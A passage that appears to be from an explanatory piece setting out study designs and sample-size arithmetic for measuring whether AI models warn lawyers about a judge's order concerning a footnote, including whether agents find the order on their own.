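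A hundred questions per condition would be enough to detect a large effect. Suppose a model gave 5 warnings without the footnote and 40 with it. The difference would be 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/100), or about 10.5 points. Researchers would need roughly 430 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 5% to 10%.

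The experiment gives the model the order, but in real life, finding the order may be the least likely step. A second test could give AI agents internet access and typical questions from a hearing before Rosenstengel, then record how often they opened the order on their own. If they opened it in 2% of sessions and warned the user in half of those, the order would lead to a warning in about one session in a hundred.

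The effect of training data is harder to measure, because models trained before and after the order will differ in many other ways. Researchers could at least ask newer models to describe the footnote without searching for it. A correct description would show that the models had learned about it, though not that they would mention it to a lawyer in court. Researchers can much more easily find out whether a software company has adopted the judge's advice, by asking the company or looking for the warning in its product.
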